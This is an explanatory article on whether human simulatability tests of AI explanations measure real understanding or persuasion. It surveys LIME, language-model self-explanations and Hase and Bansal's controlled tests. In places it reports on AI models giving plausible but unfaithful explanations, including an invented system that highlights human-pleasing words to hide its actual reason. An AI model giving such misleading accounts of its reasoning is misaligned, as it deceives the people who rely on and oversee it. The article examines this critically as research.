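# Do human simulatability tests measure understanding of AI explanations or persuasion?

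## What a simulation test asks people to do

In a simulation test, people try to predict an AI model's output. They make some predictions with an explanation of the model and some without. The experimenters compare each prediction with the model's actual output and credit the explanation with any improvement in accuracy. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people, use these tests because they want stronger evidence than a reader's impression that an explanation makes sense. Critics doubt that the tests provide it, because an explanation can change people's predictions just by being convincing.

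### Models and explanations

A model here is a program that has learned from data to turn an input (a loan application, a film review, a question) into an output (a decision, a label, an answer). Most modern models contain too many numbers for anyone to work out why an input led to an output by reading them. An explanation is anything shown to people to help them understand why.

One common form of explanation is the feature-importance list, which gives each part of the input a weight for how far it pushed the output one way or the other. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), gets its weights by running the model on many altered copies of one input and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal applied LIME to a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The model labelled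 one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. In LIME's list, the positive weights for "funny" and "moment" plus the formula's baseline added up to 1.04, while the weight for "sucks" was only −0.23.

The other form is the written self-explanation, in which a language model (a system that generates text, such as GPT-4) justifies its answer in prose. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and adds that all birds can fly. A reader who takes this explanation as the model's actual reasoning should expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too.

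Neither form of explanation directly shows how the model works. LIME's formula approximates the model only near one input, and a self-explanation is more text from the same model, which may or may not describe what produced the answer.

### Two meanings of "simulatability"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used "simulatable" to describe a property of the model itself. In his strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, meaning they can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A short decision tree (a flowchart of yes/no questions) meets this standard, but no family of models meets it automatically. Lipton points out that a very deep tree or a linear formula with a great many terms may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable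 ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the word this way, and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted evidence from people. They do not use the word "simulatability", but they describe the two tasks later researchers use to measure it. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an explanation, an input and the output, and has to say what must change to get a different output from the model.

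Hase and Bansal applied the term "simulatability" to these tasks, calling a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In their version of the counterfactual task, the experimenter edits the input and the participant predicts the new output. This version, which is now what "counterfactual simulation" usually means, is easier to run at scale than the earlier one, in which participants had to invent the edits.

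A large language model fails Lipton's test whatever explanation comes with it, because nobody can work through its calculations by hand. Researchers can run the measured test on any model, but the score applies only to the particular people, explanation and inputs tested. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) falls between the two senses. It had online participants calculate the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression or a neural network by hand and then work out the output for an altered input, which gives a score for Lipton's property. The dispute about persuasion concerns the measured sense, in which people learn about the model through an explanation.

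### A forward item and a counterfactual item

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The model refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed a third of their income or who has been in their current job for less than a year. Participants in the test do not know these rules. They see an applicant who earns $3,000 a month, repays $1,200 of debt each month and has held her job for two years. The model refused her, and the explanation reads: "Refused because repayments take up 40% of income. The limit is a third."

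For a forward item, the experimenter now shows a different applicant, who earns $5,000, repays $2,000 and has been in the same job for ten years, but hides the model's output. A participant relying on common sense would expect approval, given the good income and steady job. One who has picked up the one-third limit will predict a refusal, which is correct because repayments again take up 40% of income. That prediction would be correct even if this applicant were certain to repay the bank, since the score depends only on what the model does. People can easily give their own opinion instead, so Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, presented the language model as a "robot" and told participants to predict its answer rather than state their own beliefs. The explanation in this item concerns the earlier applicant because an explanation of the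 second applicant's result would contain the word "refused" and give the answer away.

A counterfactual item uses the first applicant again. The participant sees her details, the refusal and the explanation, then predicts what the model would decide if her income were $3,300 instead of $3,000. Repayments would take up 36% of her income, so the model would still refuse. Someone who knows only that more income helps will probably predict approval.

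*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares feature weights put into words against rationales the model writes itself. Its counterfactual test uses the original input x, the model's output y on x, an edited input x′ and the explanation e. The predictor P, a person or language model, predicts the model's output on x′ once from (x, y, x′) and once from (x, y, e, x′), so the two rounds differ only in e.

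The table follows one imaginary participant through five edits to the refused applicant.

| Edit | Repayments as share of income | Model's output | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to $4,000 | 30% | approve | approve (right) | approve (right) |
| Income rises to $3,300 | 36% | refuse | approve (wrong) | refuse (right) |
| Ten years in the job, not two | 40% | refuse | approve (wrong) | refuse (right) |
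| Repayments fall to $900 | 30% | approve | approve (right) | approve (right) |
| Income rises to $4,000, but only six months in the job | 30% | refuse | refuse (right) | approve (wrong) |

The participant gets three of five right without the explanation (60%) and four of five with it (80%). Simulation gain is the accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without them, so here it is 20 percentage points. Five answers from one person are too few to conclude anything, since a single lucky guess could produce the entire gain.

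The gain is also a net figure, because the explanation corrected two predictions and made one wrong. In the last row, the participant had a correct hunch about the short time in the job but dropped it because the explanation mentioned only the debt limit.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the same subtraction and then divide by the room left for improvement:

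normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the loan example, this gives 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, so the explanation produced half of the possible improvement. A negative value means the explanation misled people on balance. Real gains tend to be smaller. Mayne and colleagues tested the self-explanations of 18 language models, using other language models as the predictors, and found raw gains between 3.8 and 10.8 points.

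Some experiments look like simulation tests but involve no trained model. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) hand-wrote sets of rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, to check a given recommendation (a task called verification), or to say whether a change in the facts would make a difference. This is a good way to find out which rules people can follow, but it can't test whether an explanation matches a model, because there is no model to compare the rules with.

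### Four questions that people confuse

A simulation gain bears on whether people can predict the model. Studies of explanations also ask three other things, and readers often take an answer to one for an answer to another:

- Can people predict the model? The experimenter asks for the model's output and scores the reply against the real one.
- Do people like the explanation? The experimenter asks for a rating, or for a choice between two explanations.
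- Do people adopt the model's answer as their own? This is reliance. The experimenter shows the model's answer and records what people then decide.
- Is the explanation faithful, i.e. does it reflect how the model actually reached its output? Participants cannot settle this by giving their opinion.

Participants' ratings of explanations were a poor guide to how accurately they predicted the system's output. Hase and Bansal asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system produced its output. Across 640 responses on film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This interval shows no detectable link, but it does not rule out a small one.

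*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed that people's reliance on a model can also vary separately from their ability to predict it. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants saw the details of a New York apartment and guessed what price a model would predict. They then saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The gap between their guess and the prediction measures simulation, and the gap between the prediction and their own estimate measures reliance. All versions of the model predicted the same prices, but they used either two or eight features and either showed their coefficients or appeared as a black box.

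People simulated the small, visible formula best, but the researchers found no sign that they followed it more closely, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. The model priced two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, much too high, and participants who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who could not. Information overload probably explains this, because the difference essentially vanished in a later experiment once participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. So a good simulation score is not evidence that people will know when to overrule the model.

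Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to define. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task, even though the highlights would reflect nothing about how the model reached its output. Conversely, Chen and colleagues note that a complete list of a model's internal weights is perfectly faithful but almost useless to a human predictor.

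Researchers disagree about whether a simulation gain can be used to measure faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues say it can, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. Hong and Roth ran a very similar test but explicitly decline to draw this conclusion, because an explanation can improve predictions and still be an after-the-fact story. Their caution seems right, since a gain shows that the explanation carried information about what the model does, but not that it described how the model does it. Other measures are not obviously better, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can change with the task and the model.

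### Understanding and persuasion

In a simulation test, understanding a model means knowing what its output depends on in a way that carries over to new inputs, including those the model gets wrong. The model's errors matter because a person who knows the subject can often predict its correct answers without knowing anything about the model.

Persuasion is a change in belief or confidence that would occur whether or not the explanation matched the model's behaviour. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, and it does not require rhetoric or an intention to win anyone over. It also differs slightly from the usage in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), where "persuasiveness" means plausibility, which is a property of the explanation rather than a change in the reader.

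A plausible explanation can mislead a reader even when every statement in it is true. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that it also considers pork belly hard to find there, but it answered no when asked. Newer models still do this. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

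The reasons Hong and Roth collected from participants show readers using explanations in both ways. One participant took a criterion from the explanation, that a school lunch programme serves eligible students, and applied it to a follow-up question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. This works whenever the model applies the same criterion. Another participant noticed that the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth classify this explanation as persuasive but not diagnostic, a type in which a plausible detail can pull people away from a correct prediction.

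An explanation can produce understanding and persuade at the same time. The loan participant believed in the one-third limit because a sentence stated it. This belief counts as understanding because the limit is real and applies to new applicants. It also results from persuasion, because the participant would have believed the same sentence if it had been false. Suppose the model ignored debts and job history and refused everyone earning less than $3,500. Given the same explanation, the participant would have made the same five predictions and still scored four out of five. Only the fourth edit, where repayments fall and income stays the same, would have revealed the mistake.

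## Why a better score may not show understanding

The loan participant could score four out of five on a false explanation. Critics of simulation tests worry about cases like this, but their objection has three versions, which need different remedies. The selection claim is about a whole field. If researchers keep the explanation methods that do best with people, those methods will increasingly match what people already expect. The measurement claim is about a single experiment, where accuracy can rise because participants became convinced either of the right answer to the task or that the model would repeat itself. The inference claim is that even when participants can predict the model, it doesn't follow that they know why it acts as it does.

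### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

The selection claim goes back to Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), a short position paper without experiments. She treats an explanation as a simple model that stands in for a complicated one, such as a small decision tree that imitates a neural network. The tree's fidelity is how closely it matches the network. A descriptive strategy is to pick the tree with the highest fidelity, typically by minimising an error measure such as the average squared gap between the tree's outputs and the network's. A persuasive strategy is to give up some fidelity for a tree that suits the user's preferences, knowledge or way of thinking.

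Herman uses "persuasive" more broadly than the definition of persuasion given earlier. Her use includes shortening an explanation, or simplifying it until it is simulatable in Lipton's sense. Cutting a tree from depth 40 to depth 10 makes it more persuasive in this sense, even though the cut may help people understand the network. Herman worries that researchers lose control of the trade-off once they use human scores to decide which methods are good, but she doesn't object to simplification itself.

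Her argument starts from studies in which users understood and trusted a model better when it matched their expectations. If that holds generally, an explanation's human score depends partly on how well it conveys the model and partly on how much it agrees with the user. When the user's picture of the model is poor, past some point the score rises as the explanation gets closer to that picture and further from the model. Researchers who design methods to score well will then also fit them to users' expectations, perhaps without knowing it. Journals publish the methods with the best results, other researchers imitate them, and the preference for explanations that match users' expectations spreads without anyone identifying it.

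Suppose the bank's model also refuses anyone who applies after midnight, because late applications coincided with missed repayments in its training records. *Explainable Machines* (2018), a law review article on automated decisions, calls such a rule nonintuitive, meaning that people can read it but can't think of a sensible reason why it should matter. One explanation method reports the midnight rule, while another leaves it out and mentions only debts and time in the job. In a test with hardly any night-time applicants, the second method will score at least as well, since participants gain almost nothing from knowing the midnight rule and some will misapply it. Researchers then keep the second method and build on it, and after a few rounds the methods in use no longer report the rules that people could not have guessed.

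People do have such preferences. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a set of rules that account for a city's high quality of living. Users found some of the rules more plausible than others, which can happen even when two rules are equally easy to apply and equally consistent with what people know. Herman writes conditionally and gives no data on whether methods have drifted as a result. But researchers do still compare methods by score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses simulatability scores from an automated agent to estimate how useful different types of explanation would be to people. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) proposes a rubric that lets evaluators mark an explanation down because its evidence seems implausible, though it notes the worry that such a criterion might encourage deception.

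Herman suggests two remedies. Researchers could work in two stages, first making the most faithful explanation they can and only then adapting it to the user. With the decision tree, they would measure fidelity at depth 40 and again at depth 10, and so find out what the cut cost. Alternatively, they could write the user's expectations into the formula that the explanation method minimises, as an explicit penalty:

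penalty = C × Σ (output the user expects − output the explanation predicts)²

The sum runs over inputs, and C is a number between 0 and 1 for "user conviction", or how far users trust their own judgement over the explanation. At C = 0 their expectations have no influence. The penalty lets researchers see the bias and reduce it. Herman concedes that any preference missing from the formula will still have an effect, and that finding out what users know takes a lot of resources. The two-stage remedy looks much easier to adopt, since researchers can publish a separate fidelity measurement alongside a simulation gain.

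Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, repeat the warning that too much attention to users' satisfaction could produce explanations that persuade people instead of interpreting the system. They separate fidelity from "persuasibility". Some of the fidelity measures they describe need no participants. A researcher alters the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's output changes. Persuasibility, however, covers both users' satisfaction and their comprehension of the explanation, and researchers run simulation tests largely to tell those two apart.

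### Gains without knowledge of the model

The measurement claim would apply even if only one explanation method had ever existed. Participants in a single experiment can improve their accuracy in two ways without learning anything about the model.

An explanation may convince participants of the right answer to the task. Suppose someone asks a quiz model whether a whale is a fish, and it answers no, adding that whales breathe air and suckle their young. A participant who was unsure about dolphins now predicts that the model will say no to dolphins too. The prediction is correct because the model gets dolphins right. But the participant has learned some zoology, and would have made the same prediction after reading those two facts in an encyclopaedia. If the model wrongly calls a manatee a fish, the participant will get that item wrong. The size of the false gain in score therefore depends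 on how many test questions the model answers correctly.

Participants may also become convinced that the model will stick to its answer. Suppose the explanation for the refused loan applicant read, "Refused. This applicant is a serious risk on every measure we consider." It contains no usable rule, but it makes the refusal sound firm, so a participant might well predict a refusal whatever the experimenter changes. Hong and Roth, who studied this habit in language-model predictors, call it anchoring. The model still refuses in three of the five edits in the earlier table. If the first edit had raised the applicant's income to $3,500 instead of $4,000, the model would have refused in four, and someone who always predicted "refuse" would have scored as well as the participant who learned the one-third limit.

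Both effects can occur even when the model is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, cites studies in which people found these explanations persuasive even though the model's answer was incorrect. It also cites the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers look right. In a simulation test, such an explanation can lower participants' scores, because a reader who mistakes a slip for sound reasoning will expect the model to reason the same way on the next question.

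### Convincing explanations can lower the score

The loan participant lost a point on the last of the five edits because of a convincing explanation. In some experiments, explanations have lowered scores overall. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. They gave the workers the correct label for each photograph and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw saliency maps, which are versions of the image that mark the regions the classifier relied on.

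In this design, workers can't use zoology to pick the true label, because it is never among the options. The maps still lowered accuracy. In the stricter of two experiments, which used 200 photographs and separate groups of workers, accuracy was 73% without the maps and 63% with them. In the other, it fell from 81% to 73%. The drops were largest for two kinds of error. Where the classifier had confused things that look alike, accuracy fell from 84% to 66% in the stricter experiment. Where it seemed to have relied on the background (for example, it labelled a bathroom with no curtain "shower curtain"), accuracy fell from 59% to 41%. The second drop is odd, because a map that marks the background should help with those photographs, but there were only 18 of them.

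Persuasion would explain the losses if workers trusted the maps over their own reading of the photograph. Shen and Huang did not test this, and they suggest more ordinary causes: the maps may capture the classifier poorly, the format may hide important information, or the methods may work badly on the images the classifier gets wrong. The choice of wrong options probably also affected the results. Shen and Huang drew them at random from about a thousand labels, so workers without maps could do well by picking the label that best matched the photograph.

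*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports a similar ordering when people evaluated an AI system's answers about short texts. They did best with no explanation, worse with human-made explanations and worst with machine-made saliency maps. The paper warns of an "explanation confirmation bias" and recommends that designers stop calling saliency maps explanations. This supports the persuasion interpretation only indirectly, because participants judged whether the AI's answers were right rather than predicting them.

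Some evidence also suggests that not every gain comes from persuasion. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants predicted an image classifier's outputs significantly better when they saw saliency maps, but they reported no more confidence in their answers. If the maps had worked by making people feel sure, confidence should have risen too. Persuasion could still have played a part, since someone can change their belief and hold the new one as firmly as the old. The benefit was also modest, with only 60.7% of predictions correct when participants saw the maps.

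### What scoring against the model achieves

Defenders of simulation tests have a good reply to much of this criticism, because participants' scores don't depend on whether they approve of an explanation. In a typical procedure, described in *ConSim* (2025), participants first read the explanation and a description of the task, then study some inputs with the model's predictions, and then predict the model's outputs on new inputs. The paper argues that scoring these predictions against the model's real outputs reduces confirmation bias. An explanation that pleases people but is wrong about the model will lead them to wrong predictions wherever the model behaves differently from what the explanation implies.

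The same reply also counters the selection claim. If the experimenter puts enough midnight applications into the loan test, the method that leaves out the midnight rule will score worse. The drift that Herman describes can happen only if an explanation can score well by being agreeable. This is always true of ratings, which had no detectable link to prediction accuracy in Hase and Bansal's experiment. It is true of simulation scores only when people can predict the model's behaviour on the test items from their own expectations. This is the normal case, because on ordinary data a good model mostly does what a sensible person would expect. Testing on new inputs is therefore not enough. The test items have to include cases where the model behaves differently from what the pleasing explanation suggests.

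### Does human judgement measure only plausibility?

Jacovi and Goldberg seem to rule out this whole approach as a way to test faithfulness. One of their guidelines is that such a test should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They argue that these judgements measure plausibility, and that people cannot judge faithfulness because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

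On a close reading, this guideline covers quality ratings rather than simulation tests. Participants in a simulation test don't have to say whether the explanation is faithful, and they can predict correctly from an explanation they find absurd. Later in the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the ways to test fidelity. This use of simulation assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, which Jacovi and Goldberg present as the field's assumption without endorsing it. Under this assumption, an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Even if the assumption holds, a bad simulation score would be weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because participants may have misread a faithful explanation.

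A second guideline is that when people use a model's advice to do their own task, such as answering trivia questions, better performance shows only that plausible explanations tend to accompany correct advice. The guideline is about reliance, but the example behind it, the imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong, also shows a problem for simulation tests. Suppose that system classifies reviews as positive or negative, and participants see its highlights on the review whose classification they have to predict. Someone who has spotted the pattern can read a positive review, notice the highlighted commas and predict that the system said "negative". They would be right every time they judged the review correctly, without learning what the system's output depends on. This method wouldn't work if participants saw highlights only for earlier reviews.

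A third guideline from Jacovi and Goldberg is the most relevant to simulation tests. It says that a faithfulness test should not use correct answers provided by humans, because these bring in people's assumptions about what the model should do. A simulation test technically complies, since the experimenter scores predictions against the model's actual outputs. But participants bring the same assumptions with them, which help them predict correctly whenever the model behaves sensibly. So the guidelines as written don't rule out prediction tasks, but the reasoning behind them often applies. Some later work makes a cruder distinction. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) says that user studies can assess plausibility but not faithfulness, and makes no exception for studies that ask for predictions.

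### Plausibility as an ethical problem

In their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People explain things to teach, assign blame or justify themselves, among other reasons. Someone who reads an explanation of an AI decision wants to know how the system reached it, not to be convinced that it was correct. If developers train the system to be plausible, its incentives no longer match the reader's. This mismatch is most harmful when the system is wrong, and they compare it to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie.

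In one invented example, a film review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. One part of the system highlights words in the review, and a second part labels the review from those words alone. The first part has learned to imitate human highlighting. It has also learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, but people avoid giving a reason like that, so it highlights "disappointed" instead. The system labels the review negative. To a reader, the highlighting seems to show honestly that the system overreacted to one word, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have made the label positive.

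"Lie" is an imprecise word for this because nobody need have intended to deceive, but the reader still ends up with a false reason. Babic and Cohen, whose work Jotwell reviews, prefer "insincere" because a simplified explanation added after the fact gives possible reasons for the system's output, which may not be the actual ones. This could matter a great deal in court. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

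A simulation test can catch the Iran case if someone thinks of the Hawaii edit. Participants who believe the highlight will wrongly predict that the edited review stays negative. Without that edit, they would keep predicting correctly for the wrong reason.

### Is predicting a model the same as understanding it?

Even if persuasion could not affect the answer to any test item, a better score would not be enough to show understanding. Babylonian astronomers are a well-known example of people who could predict without understanding. The Science 2.0 blog post *prediction vs understanding* takes the example from Toulmin and Goodfield's history *The Fabric of the Heavens*. From about 500 BCE, the astronomers calculated the behaviour of the moon and planets with surprising reliability, using fairly simple arithmetic. On one tablet, an astronomer finds the dates of successive new moons for the years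 104–101 BCE in 17 steps, without any geometrical model of how the moon moves. Persuasion played no part in these predictions, and the method worked for new months, but the astronomers could not have said why the moon behaved as it did.

An explanation can help predict a system's output through information that no reader would recognise as a reason. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* reports an experiment on systems that highlight some words in a text and classify it from those words. A separate network, which received only the positions of the highlights and not the words, correctly guessed one system's verdict on film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% for chance. The paper notes that this does not prove the system itself relied on the positions.

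Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much to conclude from successful prediction. *Explainable Machines* calls simulation a "remarkably flat and functional definition of understanding" because it covers what a model would do under different circumstances but not why. The article also treats simulation as the minimum that any richer definition would require. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), which asks whether AI systems understand what they do, requires more. It defines understanding as grasping why one's actions work, so a system that succeeds at a task but makes up the mechanism has not understood. Its second criterion, the ability to tell where a pattern applies and where it fails, would also suit human participants.

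Many philosophers describe understanding as a set of abilities, such as following an explanation, answering questions about changed cases and making predictions. On that view, a participant who predicts well already understands the model to some degree, and one who could also change its behaviour on purpose would understand it better. The philosopher Henk de Regt's kind of understanding does not even depend on things being true, according to *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, a Brain Inspired interview about his work. By that standard, believing the false one-third limit might count as understanding if it served the participant's purposes, which seems too generous for research meant to catch misleading explanations. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) points out that explainable AI aims at understanding but has not clearly defined it.

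Understanding, defined earlier as knowing what the output depends on, requires more than correct prediction but less than knowledge of the mechanism. Suppose one bank calculates each applicant's repayments as a share of income, and another looks the applicant up in a table that gives the same decisions. Someone who knows the one-third limit and the job rule understands both models in this sense, and no prediction item could show which bank uses the table. In the Iran case, by contrast, the participant is wrong about what the output depends on, and a better-chosen item can show it. Many complaints that a test measured "mere prediction" are probably about cases like this, which call for a better test.

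Even where a better score doesn't show understanding, defenders can answer that prediction is worth having. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes simulatability as a shift away from internal faithfulness and towards usefulness. The blog post on the Babylonians raises a similar question about medicine, whether doctors who can predict a gene variant's effect on cancer risk need to know why it has that effect. *State of the field*, by Douglas and Magnus, surveys how philosophers of science value successful predictions of unexpected phenomena. The philosophers it covers disagree considerably about what such success shows, but some value prediction as a means to other ends.

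Whether prediction is enough depends on what the person has to do next. A loan applicant who wants to know if another $300 a month would change the decision needs only a correct prediction. An engineer who has to remove the midnight rule without breaking the rest of the model needs to find out where the rule comes from, and predicting every midnight refusal won't help her much with that.

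## A controlled human test, step by step

Even someone who only wants to predict a model needs to know whether any improvement came from the explanations. Participants in a simulation test also learn from seeing the model's outputs, and most people get better at an unfamiliar task with practice. Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to separate the effect of explanations from these influences, and later tests have copied their procedure. The procedure fixes several faults of earlier designs, but it lacks one control group.

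### An earlier design

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested a model nicknamed Vicki that answers questions about images. Each of 280 online workers got one question, such as "Is it raining?", paired with 100 images, 50 for training and 50 for testing. Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others picked its exact answer from a list of 1,000. Some groups also saw explanations, such as a map of the image regions the model weighted most heavily, or a chart of its confidence in its top five answers with the answers hidden.

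Workers learned a lot from feedback alone. Some saw what Vicki had actually done after each training guess. In the test, they were 13.09 points better than workers who got no feedback at predicting whether Vicki would be right, and 29.84 points better at predicting its answer. Some noticed, for example, that Vicki was bad at counting. Adding explanations to the feedback produced no detectable further improvement. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

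Most of the groups given explanations also saw them during the test, for the same answers they had to predict. If their scores had gone up, it would have been unclear whether the workers understood Vicki or had read the answer off the explanation. This problem, called leakage, is worse for methods like LIME, whose explanations include an estimate of the model's output.

### The forward test

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would label film review excerpts as positive or negative. Others predicted whether a network would label a person as earning more than $50,000 a year, based on a record of personal details. The networks labeled 81% of the reviews and 83% of the records correctly. Each test used one dataset and one type of explanation, and ten students came back for a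 second test with a new combination. After exclusions, 39 tests remained.

The forward test has four phases:

1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's output, but no explanations.
2. The participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The participant returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
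4. The participant predicts the model's outputs for the same new inputs again.

The result is participants' accuracy in phase 4 minus their accuracy in phase 2. For the bank's model, a participant would study 16 past applicants and the bank's decisions, predict the decisions on a new batch, reread the first 16 with a reason attached to each decision, and then predict the decisions on the new batch again. The explanations cover only the first 16 applicants, so participants have to learn something from them that applies to other applicants.

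Participants also have to remember what they learned. Some of the students reported that this was hard once the examples were gone. A low score can therefore mean that an explanation was hard to remember, even if the participant understood it at the time.

### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test has two rounds and no separate study phase. In the first round, participants see an input, its correct label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, then predict the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they answer the same 16 or 32 questions with an explanation of the original output added.

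A program made the edits at random, changing one to three values in a personal record or swapping up to five words in a review for words with similar uses. Some of the results were strange, such as a review that had called a film bittersweet and "rich with human events" but now called it teary and "vibrant with devoid events". This edit changed the model's output from positive to negative, but only 7 of 13 responses were correct after participants had seen explanations. One explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive output, so it did not apply to the edited review, which no longer contained that word.

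Hase and Bansal concede that no real review would read like this. They keep such items because the model gives an output for any input, and they want to test all of its behaviour. This is reasonable for researchers looking for hidden weaknesses in a model, but less so for those who want to know whether explanations help with realistic inputs.

### Four safeguards

Hase and Bansal say they are the first to combine four design choices. They keep the explained examples separate from the test items to prevent leakage. They measure the effect of explanations against a baseline in which participants see the same examples without explanations. They balance the items by whether the model is right or wrong, so that guessing the correct label doesn't work. They also require participants to make a prediction for every item.

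Requiring participants to predict every item exposes explanations that apply to very few inputs. Suppose an explanation gives only the rule that the bank refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. Participants who may skip items can answer only for the few applicants with new jobs and score 100% without knowing anything about the debt limit.

The combination may well have been new, but Hase and Bansal seem to be wrong in writing that no earlier evaluation had a baseline of unexplained examples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had groups who trained with feedback but no explanations, and a group who saw explanations only during training.

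Later researchers have not always kept the safeguards. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified texts themselves, then received an explanation and predicted the model's output. If the explanations were for the same texts, as the description suggests, they could reveal that output. The two rounds also seem to involve different tasks, since participants gave their own classification in the first and predicted the model's in the second.

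### Which explanations helped

The experiment compared LIME's weighted lists with four other types of explanation. A prototype explanation shows the stored example that the model calculates as closest to the input, because that example determines the output. Anchor gives a short rule under which the output will very probably stay the same. A decision-boundary explanation edits the input step by step until the output flips. A composite explanation combines LIME with the other three.

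Participants gave 2,166 responses across all conditions. Before seeing explanations, they correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for film reviews and 70.7% for income records. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two result columns split the responses by dataset, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

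| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

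Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. LIME added 11.25 points on income records (p = .014), and prototypes added 9.53 points in counterfactual tests (p = .032). The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the true change were zero.

Neither result is strong. Hase and Bansal found two positives among 20 estimates, but at a 5% threshold we would expect one false positive even if no explanation had any effect. The usual strict correction (Bonferroni) divides the threshold by the number of estimates, lowering it to .0025. That is too harsh here because the two halves of the table reuse the same responses, but both results would also miss the .005 threshold for ten estimates.

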